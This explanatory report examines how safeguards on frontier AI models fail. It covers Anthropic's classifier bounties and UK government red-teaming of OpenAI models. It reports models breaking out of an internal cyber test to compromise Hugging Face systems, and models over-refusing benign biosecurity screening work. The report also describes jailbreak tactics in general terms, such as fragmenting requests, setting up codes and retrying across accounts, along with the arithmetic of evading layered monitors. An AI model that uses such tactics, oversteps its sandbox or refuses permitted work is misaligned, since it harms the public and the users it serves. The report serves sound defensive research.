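# How safeguards on frontier AI systems fail under misuse, partial deployment and adversarial pressure

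## What safeguards are and what it means for them to fail

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to write software, look for security holes and plan laboratory work. A model that can help a hospital repair its network could also help a criminal break into it, and a model that can help fix a vaccine experiment could also help someone grow a pathogen. A safeguard is any measure that stops, detects or deters the harmful uses that a model's capabilities would allow.

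Several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science. The report also concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from giving even well-known and plainly harmful kinds of help, such as instructions for committing crimes.

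### Capability and safeguard

Safeguards govern which of its capabilities a model will use, and for whom. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the variants shared the same underlying model and the same knowledge of virology but had different safeguards: some had full production safeguards, one had its biological classifiers switched off, and an unreleased one had no biological safeguards.

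Making a model more capable does not by itself strengthen its safeguards. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading laboratories, reported that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist attack. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes how someone can also copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards by training a second model on its answers. The second model gains skills, for example in cybersecurity, but none of the restrictions on their use.

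Developers can remove a capability from a model by filtering dangerous material from its training data or by retraining it to "unlearn" a subject. Bengio and colleagues report that unlearning is still fragile and also impairs some legitimate uses. If the capability remains, protection depends on the layers of safeguards around the model.

### One request, layer by layer

A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to harm people might use the same words to ask a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists this kind of help among the things the company restricts. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Companies arrange their layers of safeguards differently, but a request typically passes through them as follows.

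The company already knows something about the account and may have verified the holder's identity. Some companies offer trusted access, which gives vetted scientists and security staff help that the public version withholds. An account check covers the person but not the question, so it misses respectable customers with bad aims and intruders using stolen logins. Account checks are also harder when a business builds an app on a model, because thousands of people may use it through one account, so OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user.

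The next safeguard is an input classifier, a separate automated system that reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. It doesn't read the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered fragments of a harmful request through a longer text, so that nothing in the input looked dangerous until the model put the pieces together.

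If the request passes, the model itself may decline it because of refusal training, in which developers train the model on examples of requests it should turn down and requests it should answer. The model can use the whole conversation to decide, but it cannot check what the user says, and a user can easily invent a university laboratory to justify a request. Developers also need examples of an attack before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues call the result a game of cat and mouse, and mention one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public.

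While the model composes its answer, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. An activation classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that detects patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany harmful content. Because the model already computes the activations, the check takes very little extra computation. In OpenAI's version, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer on the user's screen while a slower system examines the text.

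Probes are too sensitive to wording. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that certain words set off false alarms in harmless contexts, while ethical-sounding language, such as "responsible money laundering", could make a probe miss an unethical request. Developers therefore tend to back the probe with a stronger check. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the probe decides clear cases alone, and a larger language model handles those with scores between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds changes how much compute the larger model uses.

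An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Dangerous instructions in plain words are easier to recognise in the answer than in the request. But if the request sets up a code, a classifier that sees only the answer may be unable to interpret it. Cunningham and colleagues responded by having one classifier check the request and answer together.

The safeguards described so far work within one conversation. Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations or accounts, usually after the answers have gone out. Forty questions about a stalled experiment over two months, each a step further along, are more concerning than a single question. OpenAI may respond to a worrying account with extra monitoring, tighter blocking or a ban, but these measures can't retract answers already given, and a banned user can try to open another account. Decomposition, which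 means splitting a harmful project into parts that each look harmless, is also hard to detect through monitoring, especially when the parts go to different companies.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Whether something counts as one depends on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. In a July 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic listed the kinds of harm that the model's cybersecurity classifiers should prevent and the kinds they do not block. If the model helps with something on the second list, nobody has bypassed those classifiers, because Anthropic chose not to have them block it.

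Many jailbreaks produce one bad answer and then stop being useful. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, and Davies compares it to a recipe that reliably yields harmful and accurate information. Testers define the threshold differently. Cunningham and colleagues require the method to succeed on a majority of the target questions in a domain. OpenAI describes a method that succeeds across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft rating scheme in November 2026 that gives its top score for scope to a jailbreak that works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

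"Testers found no universal jailbreak" is therefore a weak claim unless we know the threshold and how hard the testers tried. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI complained that laboratories had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparison with their previous model.

### When layers multiply and when they don't

Companies use several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this by its common name, defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the probability that an attack succeeds by multiplying together each layer's probability of missing it, assuming the layers fail independently.

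Suppose an input classifier, a model's refusal training and an output classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and two of the layers add no protection. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, testers need to measure each layer's miss rate on attacks that have already beaten the layers before it, which requires a supply of such attacks.

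Real systems fall somewhere between layers that fail independently and layers that miss the same attacks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared two classifiers with very different designs on the same prompts and found that only 23% of their errors overlapped. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, that much overlap would let roughly 2% to 4% through both, depending on how the overlap is counted, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently.

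OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest a much closer overlap. They give the monitoring system's recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches, on a deliberately hard test set:

| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Recall overall | Missed overall | Missed if the two checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

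The last column is calculated by multiplication. In cybersecurity, the two checks together did barely better than the check on answers alone. This reading assumes that all the figures come from the same examples and that a catch by either check counts, which OpenAI does not state explicitly. Both checks belong to one monitoring system, so it is not surprising that they miss some of the same examples. However, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them.

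All these overlaps were measured on fixed collections of prompts. An attacker searches for prompts that beat every layer, so the overlap in a real attack is probably larger.

A strong layer can also hide a weak one. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening when the system's biological classifiers were off. Every variant with production safeguards refused all of them. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have had no reason to suspect that the model itself rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

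### Rare harm among ordinary requests

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. It would block about 99 harmful requests and 100,000 legitimate ones.

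| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,899,901 |

The classifier catches 99 harmful requests and blocks about 100,000 legitimate ones, so roughly one blocked request in a thousand was harmful. A reviewer who spent a minute on each blocked request would need almost 1,700 hours. Perfect recall would catch one more harmful request, while halving the false positive rate would avoid blocking about 50,000 legitimate ones.

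This is why developers try to cut refusal rates by fractions of a percent. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited their use, and the newer system flagged 0.05%. On 10 million requests, the earlier rate would mean 38,000 blocks and the newer one 5,000. The newer system uses a classifier that needs little compute to pass suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Because the first classifier blocks nothing by itself, it can have a low threshold for suspicion, and in one version it sent on about a tenth of all traffic.

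A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, and some developers block a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Refusal training involves a similar trade-off. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of benign requests without needless refusal, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

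### Four kinds of failure

People say "the safeguards failed" about very different events. In the simplest case, a safeguard applied to a harmful request but did not stop it. How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's draft gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools.

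A safeguard can also work well but not cover the route someone takes. Partial deployment means that safeguards cover only some of the products, models, users or tests through which people can reach a capability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test when its models broke out and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026). Gaps also occur within a single product. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages scarce in their training data.

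Detection fails when the developer doesn't learn of abuse, whether or not the harmful answer was blocked. If a harmful answer gets past the classifiers and the account loses access a few days later, blocking failed but detection worked. A patient user who never sends anything that looks harmful may trigger neither a block nor an alert. The developer's statistics omit these cases, so a low count of detected abuse is poor evidence that little abuse occurred.

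Safeguards can also do harm by blocking or slowing legitimate work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen genetic sequences for danger, which is defensive work. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of 100 benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18. They refused even more of the sequences that stood in for toxins (57 and 71 respectively), which a screener most needs to examine. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. In computer security, Bianco argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack, while attackers work without such limits. He writes for Cisco Talos, which sells incident response and so has an interest in the argument. Bengio and colleagues add that action against suspicious users can hinder beneficial research on AI safety.

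### The attacker's advantage

A defender has to block every route to misuse, because an attacker needs only one that works and can retry after every failure. The defender also has to keep the product useful to virologists and programmers. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, but acknowledges that they can get in the way of benign users.

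Safeguards that stop almost every attack can still fail against someone who keeps trying. In the invented example with independent layers, 0.1% of attacks get through. Someone who makes 1,000 separate attempts, each with that chance, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. But an attacker with twenty accounts can make 50 attempts on each, which raises the chance back to 63%.

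Serious harm usually takes many steps, which helps the defender. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If a project needs 20 answers and each request has a 50% chance of getting through, the chance that all 20 get through on the first try is about one in a million. An attacker who retries will eventually get all the answers, but only after about 20 blocked requests on average, which account-level monitoring can detect. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because, if it works on the first request, it will probably work on most of the others, leaving few blocked requests to alert anyone.

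## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, tested by bounty hunters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question and so in effect remove a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They argue that a novice trying to build such a weapon needs detailed answers to nearly every question and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is therefore of little use to that person.

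Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. In one test they found no universal jailbreak in roughly 4,700 hours, and in another they found one within a week.

### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that names kinds of content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests for each kind of content, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It then adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors and trains the classifiers on the full set. When a new danger appears, staff can add a rule and generate examples of the danger without waiting for real ones.

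Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples generated from the list of allowed content improved resistance to attack by over 40%. They set each classifier's threshold according to how many harmless requests it may block. If a classifier flags chemistry homework as weapons work, they have to set it more leniently, and more attacks get through.

In the original design, one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user sees the answer as it is written, so a late cut can leak harmful content. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system stopped too late in 117.

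The output classifier can't interpret a code that the user has set up, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to establish one. The output classifier therefore depended on the input classifier to stop this kind of attack.

### The first bounty

Anthropic ran its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, through the bug bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the bottom of that range. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got all ten answered.

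To grade the answers, the researchers asked a model without safeguards the same questions and listed the key information in its replies. A language model then scored each participant's answers against this list. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the model without safeguards, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced passing answers to all ten questions.

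None of the 113 reports managed this. Nine passed on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five. One report appeared to succeed until Anthropic found a bug that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count this report because the classifier had worked, although a real attacker would still have received the text.

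The high scores probably overstate what the attackers achieved. Many reworded a question until it was about something harmless, or drew out an answer so long that it covered the checklist. When the researchers ran a sample of the attackers' prompts on a model without safeguards, only about 16% produced a passing answer. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier to 2%, and adding the output classifier to 0.5%.

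The classifiers provided most of the protection. Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six in seven of those that remained, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest.

The prototype tested in the bounty also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic could not release it.

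### A cheaper version and a public challenge

For the next version, Anthropic built the classifiers from a smaller model, expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. Its rules covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it with machine-generated jailbreak prompts instead of human attackers. According to Anthropic's post on the system (February 2025), 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added.

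The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few for Anthropic to rule out chance. Chemists would have noticed the change more than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations and 26% of a set of harmless but very difficult chemistry questions.

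From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one at a time, with feedback from an automated grader on whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count equals the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out people who didn't.

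Four participants, one of them a team of two, cleared all eight levels, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second method borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the method for some other questions. It decided that the remaining two methods did not meet its criteria. The four shared $55,000. Anthropic later wrote that a "bug bounty program" had turned up one universal jailbreak, which fits this challenge but not the earlier two-month bounty.

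The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. A criminal has no grader and would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and patch the weaknesses their users found. However, the grader's refusals sometimes put participants at a disadvantage. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, although Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

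Anthropic put the classifiers into regular use in May 2025. Its safeguards report from that month lists them alongside after-the-fact monitoring, access controls and a continuing bounty. Anthropic said at the time that it expected people to find new jailbreaks. It also said that it did not aim to stop non-universal ones or to withhold single facts that anyone could look up.

### Judging the question and the answer together

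Later attackers hid harmful requests from the input classifier by breaking them into scattered pieces, and hid the answers from the output classifier by having Claude disguise them.

The successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaces the pair with one "exchange" classifier. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the conversation as each new batch of the answer arrives. If the user and Claude have agreed that an innocent word stands for a chemical, the classifier has that agreement in its input when it judges the answer. Scattered pieces are also easier to detect once Claude starts putting them together.

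Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as methods that drew answers half as detailed as an unrestricted model's on more than five of eight questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. But the exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the pair because it ran a larger model on the answers.

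The final version takes far less computation than either of them, partly because its first stage is a probe. The probe multiplies each of Claude's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one mid-sized open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

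Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that sentence as 50% likely to be harmful, even though the sentence itself is fine. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This weighting put almost no penalty on scoring an innocent opening as harmless, but a heavy one on a confident false alarm. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

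If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage, which still uses the probe's score because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

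| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

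There is little doubt that the final system uses much less compute than the early 2025 version. Anthropic puts its use at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7%.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the January 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own build of the older pair of classifiers for comparison, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences in models and users may account for some of the gap.

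The counts are too small to rank the newer systems by robustness. If the final system were as easy to break as the older pair, 198,000 attempts should have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. If it were only as robust as the exchange classifier, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, although people learn from their failures and reuse what works, but it still gives a fair idea of how little a single discovery shows about robustness.

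Attackers who got past the older classifiers also lost some of the model's ability. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising methods to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. They found the gap between the two worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

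### What a bounty can show

Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on a majority of the target questions, but when they report that nobody found one in the final system, they mean that no method passed on all eight questions. The single high-risk vulnerability passed on at least six, so it looks like a universal jailbreak by their own definition.

During the 2025 challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the all-or-nothing test, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The argument for the strict test is that making a weapon takes many steps, and someone who gets stuck on any one of them ends up without a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with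 a half-detailed one. Based on the results of their most successful bounty hunter, they also assume that an attacker gets full answers to 60% of the questions and half-detailed answers to the rest. On these assumptions, the classifiers cut the chance of completing all 50 steps from about 8% to about two in a million.

That result depends heavily on assuming that nobody gets a second try. If the person notices each failure and can repeat the step once with the same odds, the chance of finishing is about 88% without the classifiers and 7% with them. The classifiers then reduce that chance about thirteenfold instead of tens of thousands of times. Sharma and colleagues present their model only as an illustration, and acknowledge that real people can recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. Partial jailbreaks therefore deserve more attention than they get when only ten out of ten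 counts as a pass.

The length of the test matters too. If discoveries came at random at a steady rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would be compatible with one every 1,600 hours or so, which is under a year's work for one person. The public challenge would have ended with a clean result if Anthropic had closed it after five days. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike was still saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although someone had cleared every level (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later the company confirmed one. The final version of the successor has had about 1,736 hours of attack, less than half as many as the challenge.

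Bounty hunters found no method that made the two-stage system without a probe answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks in the same system. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that automated search has since defeated the strongest classifiers that companies had deployed. Hours of bounty testing therefore mostly measure what the participants can do, and are much weaker evidence of what a well-funded team could do.

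Rewards also shape what people look for. In the first bounty, participants could collect the reward once their answers had half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had no reason to look for anything better. Anthropic later raised the top prize to $35,000, shifted money towards methods that answered more of the questions, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail. It also gave participants practice questions and the checklists for them, which improved the quality of the submissions.

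Some people may join a bounty for free access to the model, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries as attempts only if they came from users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. Idle chat would otherwise have lowered the number of vulnerabilities per attempt and made the system look safer. Thousands of hopeless variations on a failed attack have the same effect, and the filter doesn't remove those.

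Neither the first bounty nor the public challenge tested whether Anthropic would have caught the attackers. Participants had permission to keep trying, whereas a customer who triggered the classifiers hundreds of times might lose their account long before finding a way past them. Anthropic's continuing bounty covers systems already in use, and one of its stated aims is to test whether the company's monitoring detects vulnerabilities.

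## UK government red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, measures what frontier models can do and tries to break their safeguards. In 2026 it found universal jailbreaks in the cybersecurity safeguards of two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response and released both models. AISI's testers are specialists, and for GPT-5.6 they could see parts of the defence that OpenAI hides from customers. Their results are therefore a better guide to what a skilled, well-informed attacker could do than the results of a bounty programme.

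### How AISI tests safeguards

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get a model to give answers or take actions that its developer's policy forbids. Companies take part voluntarily, as AISI notes of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI judges the strength of safeguards largely by how much working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure doesn't count the time the experts had already spent developing their skills.

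AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. For some of the timed comparisons in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), experts looked for a jailbreak that drew out forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. This standard is looser than the one in Anthropic's first bounty, which required success on all ten requests, because it sets no number of requests. But it requires better answers, since the bounty accepted any reply with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's.

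### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, though the time needed varied widely. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and over 7 hours to break another released six months later, a difference AISI puts at roughly fortyfold. AISI does not name the systems or say whether the same company made both, so the increase may not reflect one developer's progress.

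The tester jailbroke the first system by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new method for the second. This difference explains part of the gap between the two results. If someone published the second method and the company didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes.

Each figure comes from a single search, so luck also affects the comparison. If discoveries came at random at a steady rate, two equally strong systems would produce a gap this wide, in this direction, only about once in 43 pairs of tests. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, but on the same assumption the true ratio could be between about 2 and 800 (a 90% confidence interval). AISI also cautions that the comparison measures how readily the models complied, not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

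Safeguards were weaker outside biology. Davies, of AISI, reported that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says such differences arise because some monitors cover only one category of misuse, and because developers can block a subject more freely if it has few legitimate uses. Cybersecurity has many, since looking for a security hole is the same work whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it.

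### Six hours against GPT-5.5

By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had a two-stage monitor for cybersecurity. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a "safety reasoner", a language model that compared each answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocked high-risk answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, updated on 24 April 2026, describes AISI's test of these safeguards in four sentences.

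AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI, it elicited forbidden content on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. Because OpenAI wrote the queries, it has little basis for objecting that AISI defined harm too broadly, but the queries cover only the kinds of harm that OpenAI thought to include.

AISI also tested whether GPT-5.5 could break into a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had not completed it. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, but a jailbreak that keeps working through long tasks could still give an ordinary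 customer some of this ability.

OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. AISI, which had found the weakness, could not check whether the final safeguards worked before GPT-5.5 launched, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. Red teams hired by OpenAI did test the final safeguards, which blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those teams had found and verified. That result does not cover AISI's attacks.

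### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 as a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra but not to Luna. These classifiers help select conversations about biology or cybersecurity for the safety reasoner. In higher-risk uses, they can also pause an answer while the reasoner checks it. OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

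The reasoner still makes the final decision, and OpenAI found that Sol's reasoner performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Without the outer layers, Sol also resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from sending more of the right conversations to the reasoner and from widening the definition of what to block.

OpenAI's claim that the new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity is hard to interpret. If the earlier safeguards already caught more than a tenth of harmful activity, even blocking all of it could not produce a tenfold increase on the same traffic. The increase would have to include borderline work that OpenAI had previously allowed. The company does restrict some work that can serve either attack or defence, and it lets blocked users retry the prompt on a less capable model. The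 number of blocks also doesn't measure how much harmful activity still gets through.

OpenAI's automated red-teaming, in which software searches for universal jailbreaks, provides a better measure of robustness. The company used over 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips or the equivalent, about what 1,000 such chips would provide in a month. The methods included reinforcement learning, where an attacking system learns from its successes and failures.

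OpenAI then tried its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none, but that result applies only to this one jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied in order to stop it.

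### AISI's results on GPT-5.6

AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits, and these jailbreaks appeared not to lower its scores on public hacking benchmarks.

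By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. The earlier rounds support that expectation, because each one tested whether OpenAI's previous repairs generalised, and each time AISI found another way past the safeguards.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards from 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. Despite the large automated search, the month of private testing and the repairs that followed, AISI did not take long to get past the safeguards.

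### Two readings of AISI's access

AISI's testers had grey-box access, meaning they could see some of the system's workings but not all. They could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which it writes out before reaching a decision. They also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

On one reading, the test makes GPT-5.6 look weaker than it is. An ordinary attacker sees an answer stop and has to guess which layer stopped it and why. Wrong guesses take time and leave a record of blocked requests, for which the attacker may lose the account. AISI's testers could find out directly why an attempt had failed and fix it. If that made them ten times faster (an invented figure), a jailbreak that took them five hours would take an equally skilled outsider 50 hours.

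On the other reading, inside access makes up for testers having less time than real attackers. AISI had a few rounds before launch, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and they can share what they learn. They would need inside access to find a jailbreak as quickly as AISI did, but not to use one, and they can sometimes find one without it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that AISI published in February 2026, beat the best-defended systems without any view of their internal workings.

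The access therefore matters for estimating how long an outsider would take to find a jailbreak, and much less for judging whether one exists. The difference between five hours and 50 matters a good deal to a company deciding how quickly it must detect and fix jailbreaks. A longer time is less reassuring when millions of people can try to break the model for months.

AISI's access also prevents a simple comparison with GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the visibility it gave private testers of GPT-5.6 unprecedented, and AISI had the same kind of visibility. If AISI saw less of the GPT-5.5 safeguards, a similar number of hours would be consistent with real improvement. The earlier figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours are for biology, so they aren't directly comparable either.

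### Does a cyberattack take too many steps?

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model's performance suffers and the attacker's costs rise exponentially.

If an attack needs 50 turns and each independently has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Safeguards that miss 90% of individual requests would therefore stop about 99.5% of such attacks.

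That result depends on what happens after a block. If the attacker has to start over after each block, finishing takes about 1,930 turns on average, and doubling the length of the attack would multiply that number by almost 200. This is the exponential growth that OpenAI describes. But if the attacker can retry the blocked turn, finishing takes only about 56 turns, and doubling the length doubles the number of turns. A coding agent's files usually remain after an interruption, so an attacker can often resume where the agent stopped.

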